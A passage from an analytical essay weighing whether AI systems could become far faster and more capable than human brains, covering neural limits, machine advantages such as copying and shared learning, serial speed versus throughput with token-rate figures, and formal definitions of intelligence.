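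The objection already looks weaker in AI research, one of the fields on his list. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a given task from a general instruction, with people supervising. So a model with fixed parameters can do a good deal of research, including some of the research into its successor's design. But these research tasks have a beginning and an end, and a person can provide the background in writing. Continual learning is more likely to be necessary in work that lasts for years and depends on knowing particular people and places. The most direct evidence that researchers had solved continual learning would be a model that, after six months in such a job,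 did the work much better than a fresh copy with the same notes.

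## Which limits of the brain a designed system escapes

Today's models don't learn on the job as a nurse does, but a developer can make ten thousand copies of one in an afternoon. The third premise of the argument generalises from differences like this. It claims that the brain has limits a machine need not share, and that those limits hold back the brain's thinking. The first claim is largely true, but the second is true of only some limits.

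### The limits in figures

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists many of the brain's limits, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) adds figures for power and average firing rate, and *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) cites a figure for talking and reading.

| Limit | Approximate figure |
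|---|---|
| Neurons | 61 to 99 billion |
| Volume | 1,300 to 1,400 cubic centimetres |
| Fastest signals | 120 metres a second |
| Peak firing rate | 200 spikes a second |
| Average firing rate the energy supply allows | 7 spikes a second |
| Power | 15 to 20 watts |
| Working memory | Four or five items |
| Talking or reading | 60 bits a second |
| Work before fatigue | A few hours |
| Working life before decline | A few decades |

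The number of neurons in the human brain is uncertain. The usual figure of 86 billion comes from four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that a sample this small can only place the average for men between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five women's brains and got an average of 67 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. An error of that size matters little here, because engineers can make a network ten or a hundred times larger.

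A neuron can fire 200 times a second, but the brain has only enough energy for its cortical axons to average about seven firings a second. Raising neurons' top firing rate would therefore help the brain little unless its energy supply also increased.

### Why evolution did not relax them

As a brain gets bigger, its wiring grows faster than its number of cells. Linking each of *U* units directly to all the others takes *U*(*U* − 1) one-way connections, so ten units need 90 and a hundred need 9,900. Brains avoid this by connecting most neurons only to others nearby. Even so, by Hofman's figures, white matter (long-distance axons) takes up 9 per cent of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35 per cent in humans.

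Signals also have further to travel in a bigger brain. Thicker axons carry them faster, but according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and raises the signal's speed by only about 40 per cent. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) compared brain scans from 14 primate species and found that larger brains had sparser long-distance connections, so signals had to pass through more regions. The study had only one brain for several species, but the trend fits what anatomists had already found by other methods.

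Smaller neurons would shorten the wiring, but the thinnest axons are already close to the smallest size that works. Heat sometimes makes the channels that start a spike open by accident, and an axon needs many channels for these accidents to average out. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that a single accidental opening can set off a false spike in an axon narrower than about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

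At an ordinary synapse, chemicals take 0.5 to 1 millisecond to diffuse across the gap. The forum essay *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow* argues that this kind of delay is the brain's main weakness. Evolution also produced a faster kind of synapse, the electrical synapse. One reader replied that electrical synapses have almost no delay, but that they cannot inhibit the receiving neuron and they let signals through in both directions. The slower synapse evidently has advantages that make up for the delay.

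Hofman estimates that a primate brain's processing capacity would peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of the human brain. Beyond that, the extra wiring and signal delay would outweigh the benefit of more neurons. The estimate is rough because it extends trends in living primates far beyond the largest of their brains. But if it is anywhere near right, wiring alone does not explain why the human brain stopped growing at 1,400 cubic centimetres.

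### How large a fast brain could be

Bostrom illustrates the cost of slow signals by asking how big a system could be if a signal had to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. The answer takes a few lines of arithmetic:

1. The signal has 5 milliseconds for each direction.
2. At 120 metres a second, a signal in an axon covers 0.6 metres in that time.
3. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of (π/6) × 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.11 cubic metres.
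4. Light covers 1,500 kilometres in 5 milliseconds, and a sphere that wide has a volume of about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> cubic metres.

Bostrom's own figure for the machine's volume is 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet about 1,050 kilometres across. That corresponds to signals travelling at 70 per cent of the speed of light, roughly their speed in glass fibre. On either assumption, the machine could be more than 10<sup>18</sup> times larger than the brain.

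The comparison overstates the brain's disadvantage, because 0.11 cubic metres is about 80 times the volume of a human brain. A sphere with a human brain's volume is 14 centimetres across, so any axon faster than 28 metres a second would meet the deadline, and Hofman reports that the fastest ones cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. Thin axons without insulation would miss it, because their signals travel at about 1 metre a second and would take 140 milliseconds to go one way.

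In practice, thousands of chips in different buildings can work on one problem. Light in a fibre crosses a kilometre in about 5 microseconds, so the distance adds very little delay.

### Two lists of machine advantages

Bostrom named ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow as computers improve. The lists overlap considerably, and current AI systems already have many of these advantages.

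| Bostrom (2014) | Nearest entry in Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Do present AI systems have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster components | Internal processing speed | Yes |
| Faster internal communication | Internal processing speed | Partly; fetching data from memory is often slow |
| More computing elements | None, but more computing strengthens all six | Yes |
| Larger storage | Working memory and memorisation | Yes |
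| Reliability, lifespan, more sensors | Input and output speed; moving to new hardware | Yes for fast reading, backups and freedom from fatigue; vast sensor networks are prospective |
| Easy editing | None | Partly; developers can retrain a model but seldom know which parameters to change by hand |
| Easy copying | Lossless replication | Yes |
| Common goals among copies | None | Prospective |
| Sharing memories | Sharing experience at high bandwidth | During training; seldom between copies at work |
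| New mental modules | None | Mostly prospective, though models can use tools such as proof checkers |

The clearest advantage of a designed system is that it can be copied. Once a model can do a job, another copy costs only the hardware it runs on. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that a person takes two or three decades to become productive, and that raising a child to 18 in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000.

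Memory is harder to compare. Current language models can take in several books within seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. A person can hold only four or five items in mind, but after years of practice one item may be a whole chess position, recognised at a glance. A model's input is more like papers on a desk than something held in mind, because the model can consult every page at each step. This helps in checking a long contract, but it does not ensure that the model can work out how all the clauses fit together.

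The advantage of common goals is the least secure. Bostrom expected a "copy clan" of identical programs to avoid the disputes that slow down human organisations. But copies of today's models follow the instructions each is given, so two copies working for opposite sides in a lawsuit will argue against each other. Identical copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them checking one proof would be much less useful than a thousand mathematicians with different training.

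### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts most weight on shared learning. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, starts from the fact that digital computers follow instructions exactly. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it means that the same parameters work on any suitable machine. Many copies can therefore learn together:

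1. Every copy starts with the same parameters.
2. Each copy works through different data and calculates how its parameters should change.
3. The computers average these changes.
4. Every copy applies the average, and so learns from data that it never processed.

An analogue computer would compute with the physical quirks of its own components. It could use very little power, but its parameters would be useless on any other device, since no two devices have the same quirks. In 2022 Hinton called such computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). What a brain learns is also tied to its hardware. A teacher can't copy her synapses into a pupil, so the pupil has to learn by imitating what she says and does, which is slow.

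Models can share what they learn at much higher bandwidth than people can. If a model has 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each, one full exchange of changes contains 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. A person talking at 60 bits a second would need about 850 years to convey that many. Most of those bits carry hardly any knowledge, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but it is still too large for a teacher to make up by talking faster.

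Hinton concludes that digital systems probably acquire knowledge much better than brains do. He is right about the total amount, because copies of a model can pool what they learn from far more text than any person could read. But pooling doesn't increase how much the model learns from each token, and people still learn more per token than models do.

The pooling of knowledge between copies also happens mostly in training. Bostrom imagined a billion copies synchronising every hour, so that each would know what all the others had learned. At present, when one copy works out a hospital's routines, the others benefit only if they get its notes or if the developer later trains on the records. Genewein and colleagues add that records of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn from. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, for example, a system that only reads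 the files could wrongly conclude that the drug kills people.

A more general objection is that copies can share only what there is to learn, so if useful data is the scarce resource, faster sharing will just exhaust it sooner. A thousand copies could finish a library a thousand times sooner by dividing it between them, but another thousand copies would find nothing new there afterward.

Hinton answers that models can learn a good deal more from what they already have. Fortune (2026) reports his argument that a model can reason from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs, and use the inconsistency as a training signal. He thinks this could make language models "hugely smarter without a lot more data". The idea is plausible for mathematics, where a proof can settle which belief was wrong. It is weaker elsewhere, because a contradiction shows only that at least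 one belief is false, and a consistent set of beliefs about a disease can still be mistaken. Testing those beliefs requires a trial. Copies of a model could help by each collecting different results, but they would still have to wait for patients to respond.

Engineers may also have to choose between efficiency and easy copying. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that hardware which uses its own physics to compute could be much faster and use much less energy, but that each network would have to adapt to the flaws of its particular device. A machine that approached the brain's efficiency this way would therefore lose the easy copying that Hinton values in digital machines.

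### What the brain does better

A brain repairs itself while it keeps working. After a stroke, for instance, healthy areas may take over some of what the dead tissue did. A broken chip can't repair itself, but a technician can replace it and reload the model from a backup. Self-repair would therefore matter fairly little in a data centre, but a great deal in a space probe that no technician can reach.

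The brain's layout is a more important advantage. Neurons connect in three dimensions, and synapses both store what the brain has learned and help it compute. Most chips are flat and keep a model's parameters in separate memory, so they have to fetch the parameters repeatedly. NVIDIA's Rubin chip, for instance, takes 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. If a model filled that memory and used every parameter for each token, one chip could produce at most 67 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic was.

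Developers get around this limit by serving many users each time the parameters are read, spreading a model over many chips, or using only some of the parameters for each token. These methods work well, but they require chips to send data to each other. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data could take up most of the processing time and make further growth less worthwhile.

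The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence suggests that the brain's slow communication, an apparent weakness, may be useful. He defines a system's embodiment factor as its computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate. A desktop computer that performs 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second and communicates 10<sup>9</sup> bits a second has a factor of about 10. Lawrence puts a person's factor at about 10<sup>16</sup>, based on 10<sup>18</sup> operations and 100 bits a second. Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power would lower the human figure to 10<sup>13</sup>, still a trillion times the computer's.

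People can therefore share only a tiny part of what they think, and Lawrence argues that they must make up for it by keeping models of one another. In his example, someone comes home to a partner whose mother is seriously ill, says nothing, and goes to make the partner's favourite hot drink. The partner hears the kettle and bursts into tears, realising that the other already knows. The sound carries very little information, but it is enough because they understand each other so well. In later work that Genewein and colleagues discuss, Lawrence argues that machines with high-bandwidth channels may not need such compact models and abstractions, and so may never learn to form them.

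A narrow channel may explain why people think in abstractions, but other constraints could also encourage abstraction. A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, while a training set of 30 trillion tokens takes up roughly 120 terabytes. The model cannot store all the text word for word, so training favours parameters that capture general patterns. It also learns from text in which people have already expressed their abstractions. Genewein and colleagues think this may be enough for models to reason with human concepts, but they leave open whether models can form fundamentally new ones from raw data. They doubt, for example, that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would arrive at general relativity, though this is an intuition rather than an experimental result.

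Increasing the bandwidth between people and machines, as the brain-implant maker Neuralink hopes to do, might not help people much either. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the capacity of an implant, the information that a computer can decode from it and what the person means to express may grow at very different rates. Typing sixty words a minute for eight hours produces 28,800 words, but hardly any novelist writes that much in a day, because most are limited by how fast they can think of the next sentence rather than how fast they can type.

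### When removing a limit helps

An advantage such as greater size does not necessarily make a system smarter. A cow's brain is well over a hundred times the size of a mouse's, but Scientific American reports that cows are no smarter. Evidently, a small skull is not what keeps mice from thinking like primates. Part of the cow's extra brain tissue serves its larger body, which has more skin to monitor and more muscle to control. Its neurons are also bigger and further apart, and each connects directly to a smaller share of the others.

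Food seems to have limited our ancestors' brains. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may need to forage for up to eight hours a day to feed their brains and bodies. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that cooking, which began around 1.5 million years ago, let our ancestors get far more energy from the same food. Neuron counts rose at about that time from perhaps 40 billion to 60 billion, and later to 86 billion. If she is right, removing one limit allowed a large increase in ability. The evidence is indirect because researchers infer neuron counts from fossil skulls, and changes in toolmaking and social life at the time may also have contributed to the increase.

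Hofman thinks that energy and heat alone would not restrict the human brain until it was at least ten times its present size. His estimate concerns whether blood could feed and cool a larger brain, so it conflicts less than it seems to with Herculano-Houzel's account, which concerns whether an ape could find enough to eat. Data centres avoid the limit on finding food because their owners can buy more power.

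Cooking helped because primates could turn extra energy into more neurons without making each neuron much larger. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 45 kilograms. A machine likewise benefits from extra resources only if its design can use them. Neural networks have used them well, as Vegesna and colleagues' results with larger networks suggest, although the researchers also changed things other than size.

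More processors help less when the steps of a task have to follow one another. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction *f* of the work can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 90 per cent of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it 9.9 times faster, and a million make it just under 10 times faster, because the remaining tenth must still run in sequence. Extra processors can still let a system tackle a larger problem in the same time, such as considering more designs for a bridge, but they don't shorten the time the concrete takes to set.

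## What "far faster" means

Concrete takes just as long to set whoever designed the bridge, so a machine can be millions of times faster than a brain by one measure and hardly faster by another. "Faster" can refer to four different things, which a translation service illustrates:

- **Component speed** is how often a basic part can act. A transistor in the service's computers may switch billions of times a second.
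- **Serial speed** is how fast a system completes steps that must follow one another, such as writing a single translation word by word.
- **Throughput** is how much work a system completes per unit of time, counting everything it does in parallel. Ten thousand copies can translate ten thousand letters at once, but no letter is ready any sooner.
- **Task time** is how long the customer waits for the finished translation, including the time a person spends checking it.

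Claims that machines will think vastly faster than people usually start from the speed of their components. Customers, scientists and rivals mostly care about how long a task takes, and much of the machines' advantage disappears when speed is measured that way.

### The million-fold claim

Bostrom's list of the brain's limits compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run through two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety puts microprocessors at a million to a billion times the speed of neurons. All else being equal, he writes, AI systems could therefore think at least a million times faster than people. Each second would give them the equivalent of 11 days of thought, and a person would have almost no chance against them at Go or in a tense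 negotiation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more careful in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow a thousand transistor operations for each neuron spike and still conclude that a machine could do human-quality thinking ten thousand times faster than a person.

A processor cycle can't be equated with a neuron firing, because it does far less. A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses before it fires, while a single multiplication on a chip uses thousands of transistors. Yudkowsky and Soares's allowance of a thousand is a reasonable way to account for this, but it is a guess, and the real number depends on the program and the hardware.

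Counting steps gives a better number. A neuron needs about 5 to 10 milliseconds to take in signals and respond, so a brain can carry out only about a hundred steps in sequence each second. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that people do complicated things, such as recognising a face, in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain's method cannot be more than a hundred steps long. The brain must therefore do an enormous amount in parallel at each step.

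The nearest equivalent in a language model is a layer, a set of units that work at the same time and pass their results to the next set. Every token has to go through all the layers in order. GPT-3 had 96. For a model with 100 layers that writes 75 tokens a second on two-gigahertz chips, the arithmetic is:

1. The chips run through about 27 million cycles for each token.
2. Each layer therefore takes about 270,000 cycles.
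3. The model completes 7,500 layers a second.
4. A brain completes about 100 steps a second, so the model is 75 times faster.

By this count, a system whose components are millions of times faster than the brain's has only 75 times the brain's serial speed. A layer is only roughly comparable to a neural step, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. But it would have to be more than ten thousand times higher to justify Hendrycks's figure of a million.

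### Why each step takes so long

Chips spend much of that time fetching the model's parameters from memory. Spreading the model over more chips helps at first, but Cerebras (2026), which makes AI chips, explains that the chips then have to wait for one another after every layer, and that beyond a certain number, adding chips makes the model slower.

Each Cerebras chip is a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside its 900,000 processing cores. The chip can read that memory at 21 petabytes a second, about 1,100 times as fast as NVIDIA's Rubin reads its own. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol would run on these chips at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed. According to Cerebras, the parameters, numerical precision and reasoning settings are the same as in the standard version.

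This is close to the test that the third premise calls for, in which engineers relax one limit and leave the rest of the design alone. Slow data movement was evidently limiting serial speed, but memory 1,100 times faster made the model at most 14 times faster. The comparison is rough because the standard service already combines the memory of many chips, and the wafers also have to pass data to each other.

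A similar calculation shows what it would take to do the brain's work in the brain's own way a million times faster:

1. A neural step of 10 milliseconds would have to finish in 10 nanoseconds.
2. A signal in glass fibre travels 2 metres in that time, so a much larger machine would keep its distant parts waiting.
3. If 10<sup>14</sup> spikes reach synapses each second in a brain, the machine would have to look up 10<sup>20</sup> synapses a second.
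4. At one byte per synapse, that would take the combined memory speed of nearly 5,000 Cerebras wafers.

Nobody could power and cool 5,000 wafers in a space two metres across. A ten-thousandfold speed-up is much less demanding because each step could take a microsecond, which allows a machine 200 metres across. About 2,300 wafers would hold the synapses. The building would be large and expensive, but it would break no physical law. This objection therefore doesn't rule out Yudkowsky and Soares's figure as a claim about what might be possible, though no existing system comes near it. A machine that used a different method might also need fewer steps than the brain does, and the calculation doesn't limit how few.

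### How fast models write

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a ranking by a firm that tests AI models, gives speeds from the autumn of 2026, shortly before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 came out. The ten highest-scoring entries wrote between 56 and 139 tokens a second. The fastest model overall, Celeris-1, wrote 1,581.

Specialised hardware can run a small model even faster. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes a chip from the start-up Taalas with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into its circuits. Taalas says the chip produces almost 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. But the model has only 8 billion parameters, and a buyer who wants a better one needs a new chip.

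A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so one token a second is 45 words a minute. With typical round figures for adults, the comparison is:

| | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Compared with speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 40 | 0.9 | 0.3 times |
| Person speaking | 150 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Person reading silently | 240 | 5.3 | 1.6 times |
| Ten highest-scoring entries | 2,500 to 6,300 | 56 to 139 | 17 to 42 times |
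| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 34,000 | 750 | 225 times |
| Celeris-1 | 71,000 | 1,581 | 470 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 765,000 | 17,000 | 5,100 times |

To write a million times faster than a person speaks, a model would need to produce 3.3 million tokens a second, about 200 times the speed Taalas reports for its small model.

Today's ordinary serial speeds are partly a commercial choice and are clearly not close to a ceiling. Serving many users at once gets more total work out of the chips but makes each user wait longer. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reached 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 23 times the median among the companies that offer it. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) announced a version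 of GPT-6 Astra that runs on NVIDIA's graphics chips at up to eight times the standard speed.

Throughput can far exceed the speed of a single copy. When Anthropic had its Claude Mythos Preview model look for weaknesses in a cipher in 2026, the model wrote a billion tokens in roughly a week. A person would need nine and a half years of nonstop speech to say as much. The model's output averaged about 1,650 tokens a second, more than twenty times the output of a single copy running at 75 tokens a second.

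Writing more words per second does not necessarily mean answering sooner, because reasoning models work through a problem at length in writing before they reply. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest setting, typically took more than ten minutes to begin its answer and then about five seconds to write it.

Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* therefore also estimates time per task, dividing the number of tokens a model writes for a task by its overall speed. At their highest settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes 139 tokens a second and Opus 5.5 writes 94. But in a later edition of the *LLM Leaderboard*, Sonnet took 31 minutes per task and Opus took 25, because Sonnet wrote so many more tokens. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, took 41.5 minutes. GPT-6 Luna at its low setting took the least time, 36 seconds, but scored 10 on the firm's index, compared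 with Fable's 65.

### Ten bits a second

A well-known estimate makes people look slower still. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, surveyed tasks as different as typing, perceiving and memorising, and found that people do all of them at around 10 bits a second, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* recounts. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A very fast typist, for example, hits ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. By the same measure, a model that writes 75 tokens a second, at four characters each, produces 300 bits a second, thirty times the human rate.

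The estimate depends on what one counts. Zheng and Meister count only differences that change the outcome of the task, such as which key someone hits, but not how hard. For speech, *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites one measurement of about 39 bits a second, based on the sounds of many languages, and another of about 13, based on words. Lawrence's figure for talking or reading was 60.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, neuroscientists who study movement, objected in 2025 that the brain handles far more than 10 bits a second. Someone walking over rocks, for instance, continually adjusts dozens of muscles in response to what the feet and eyes detect, mostly without thinking. This is a good objection to treating 10 bits a second as a limit on the whole brain, but a weaker one to using it as an estimate for deliberate choices, such as which word to type.

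Either way, the rate of output is a poor measure of how much thinking went into it. A chess player who spends twenty minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.004 bits a second. That is about 2,500 times slower than a typist, but it doesn't mean the player is thinking 2,500 times more slowly. Likewise, the model's thirtyfold advantage in output does not show that it thinks thirty times as fast.

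### When the rest of the job takes time

Amdahl's law applies to faster machines as well as to extra processors. If a machine does 90 per cent of a job 100 times faster, the whole job goes only about nine times faster, because the other tenth takes as long as before.

GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 14 times faster on Cerebras's wafers, but in the company's own tests it finished a set of legal, financial and engineering tasks only 5.6 times faster. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic knowledge, it was 6.9 times faster. If the model ran at full speed throughout, Amdahl's law implies that writing tokens took about 88 per cent of the time on the professional tasks before the speed-up. The rest presumably went on things like running programs and waiting for other software. If that time stayed the same, a model that wrote a million times faster would finish the same tasks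 only about nine times faster.

Laboratory research has much longer waits. A team might spend four days designing an experiment and analysing its results, and ten days growing cells in between. A machine that did the thinking a thousand times faster would cut those four days to about six minutes. Each round would then take about ten days instead of fourteen, which is 1.4 times faster.

This understates what a fast thinker could do, because Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same. The machine could use the time it saves to consider thousands of possible experiments and pick more informative ones. If it then needed a third as many rounds, the project would go about four times faster. With enough equipment, it could also run several experiments at once. It would still have to wait whenever it needed the result of one experiment to choose another, and nobody knows how often better thinking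 could avoid that wait.

The gain is larger when the experiments run on computers. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. The company reports that its Ultrafast mode is starting to let them fit several rounds into a working day. Mathematics involves even less waiting, so serial speed should help more there than in biology.

### Machines and people against the clock

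Few tests time both the machine and the person. The time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, not how long they take the machine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives machine times for OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7 per cent. Whether 40 minutes is fast depends on how long an office worker would need for the same task.

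Timed exams are a little more informative. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than everyone who had taken a two-hour test that Anthropic gives to engineering applicants. The model made several attempts in parallel, so its score partly reflects throughput as well as serial speed. The test also shows who did better in two hours rather than who would reach a given standard first.

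Programming contests allow a more direct comparison of speed. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. A Google DeepMind system solved eight of them within 45 minutes and two more within three hours, but its speed did not help with the last two, which it failed to solve. The best human team solved 11, and OpenAI's system solved all 12 within the five hours.

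In 2024, METR gave AI agents and human experts the same AI research tasks and found that which group did better depended on the time allowed. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With 32 hours, the people scored twice as high as the agents, because they kept making progress after the agents had stalled. Those agents are now far out of date, and later ones can work productively for much longer.

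Genewein and colleagues mention one such job, in which AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A programmer who converted 500 lines a day would have needed a thousand working days. But no one has timed a human team on the same conversion, and a team could have divided up the work.

### Sixty hours and two years

The comparison that looks most dramatic comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature method, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included the university's researchers designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers. The team entered it in a competition to set new United States standards, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

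Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found a serious weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. One copy of the model rejected the idea too soon, but a second made it work, and the two agreed on the attack after exchanging messages. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.

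Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but the model did not do the same work 290 times faster. The two years are calendar time, during which cryptographers had other jobs and many rival entries to examine. Nobody recorded how many hours they spent looking for this weakness. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked on the problem together, so the 60 hours are not one worker's time either. The model also began with everything people had published, including the proof that showed what kind of symmetry would be useful.

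The successes Anthropic chose to describe are also a favourable sample. The company tried Mythos Preview on other ciphers too, and for some it got only small improvements. The reviewers' two years, by contrast, include the time spent on all the ideas that led nowhere.

They can also be compared by cost. At $100 an hour, $100,000 would pay for 1,000 hours of an expert's time. It is quite possible, though not known, that a good cryptographer who spent all those hours attacking HAWK would have found the weakness. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results*, observes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and applied well-known tools much more thoroughly than anyone had before. He also thinks that too few people study such problems. If he is right, the weakness had gone unfound mainly because HAWK had been studied too little, and machines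 can do a great deal of that study. This is an important practical advantage, but it is more one of throughput than of speed of thought.

Anthropic's other main result shows how checking can use up the time a machine saves. Mythos Preview took about a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack needs far too much computation for anyone to carry out, so nobody could confirm it by running it. Two of the company's researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. If the model had found the attack instantly, the project would still have taken about four weeks instead of five. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it runs in a few hours on the smallest version, and anyone can see whether it recovers the key. Green expects the need for human checking to slow progress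 on results that nobody can test so directly. Proof-checking software can do part of this work, but an expert still has to confirm that the proved statement is the one that matters.

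## What "far better" means, and how AI now compares with people

A system can be very fast without being clever. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adapts an illustration from the novelist Vernor Vinge, in which a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has spent thousands of years training a dog, and that the argument is speculation until someone tries it on a simulated one. Yampolskiy is right, but his reply gives no reason to expect speed to produce ability. The fourth premise holds that machines would be far better than people as well as far faster, and the evidence for "better" has to come from the quality of their work.

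### Better than whom

The easiest standard to meet is the typical person. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be well above the median at many of these tasks, because current models already perform at that level on many and fall short mainly in generality.

Matching the best living expert is a harder standard, especially if one system has to do it in every field, because nobody is both a leading tax lawyer and a leading number theorist. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that only matched experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a superintelligence, but they reserve the word for something stronger.

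Under their own test, a superintelligence must reliably outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means doing 200,000 years of skilled work in one year. The experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without such a limit, no system could pass, because the experts could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

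Genewein and colleagues admit that nobody could run such a test, and they think people might not recognise a superintelligence if they gave it only everyday tasks. The fourth premise requires less, because a system that reliably beat the leading specialists in nearly every field would be far better than people in any ordinary sense, even if a company of 20,000 people could still outdo it over a decade.

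### One score for everything

Some researchers have tried to define "better" without mentioning people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked on Genewein's paper, surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ)

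Here π is the system under test and μ is an environment that provides rewards, such as a game or a stock market. *V*(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale with a fixed maximum. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and simpler ones get more weight. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

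AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, gives simpler explanations more weight, and plans accordingly. A specialist could beat it in a particular environment, but no agent has a higher average. AIXI is impossible to build because no computer can carry out its calculations. No computer can calculate an agent's exact score either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says the formula is unsuitable for evaluating real systems directly.

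The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a reason to give simple environments more weight. Genewein and colleagues mention a related criticism, that an average over all computable worlds may have little to do with usefulness in this one. For example, a hospital choosing a diagnostic system doesn't need to know how it would perform under different laws of physics.

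Legg and Hutter also left limits on time and computing power out of their definition, because they thought including them would be "either superfluous, or wrong". By their measure, a system that needs a billion dollars to answer a question is as intelligent as one that needs a dollar. The larger argument can't ignore cost, but it deals with it in its first premise. The formula is useful mainly because it shows that an overall ranking of minds makes sense and that the ranking has a top, but it can't be used to measure how far below the top people are.

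### Too many kinds of intelligence

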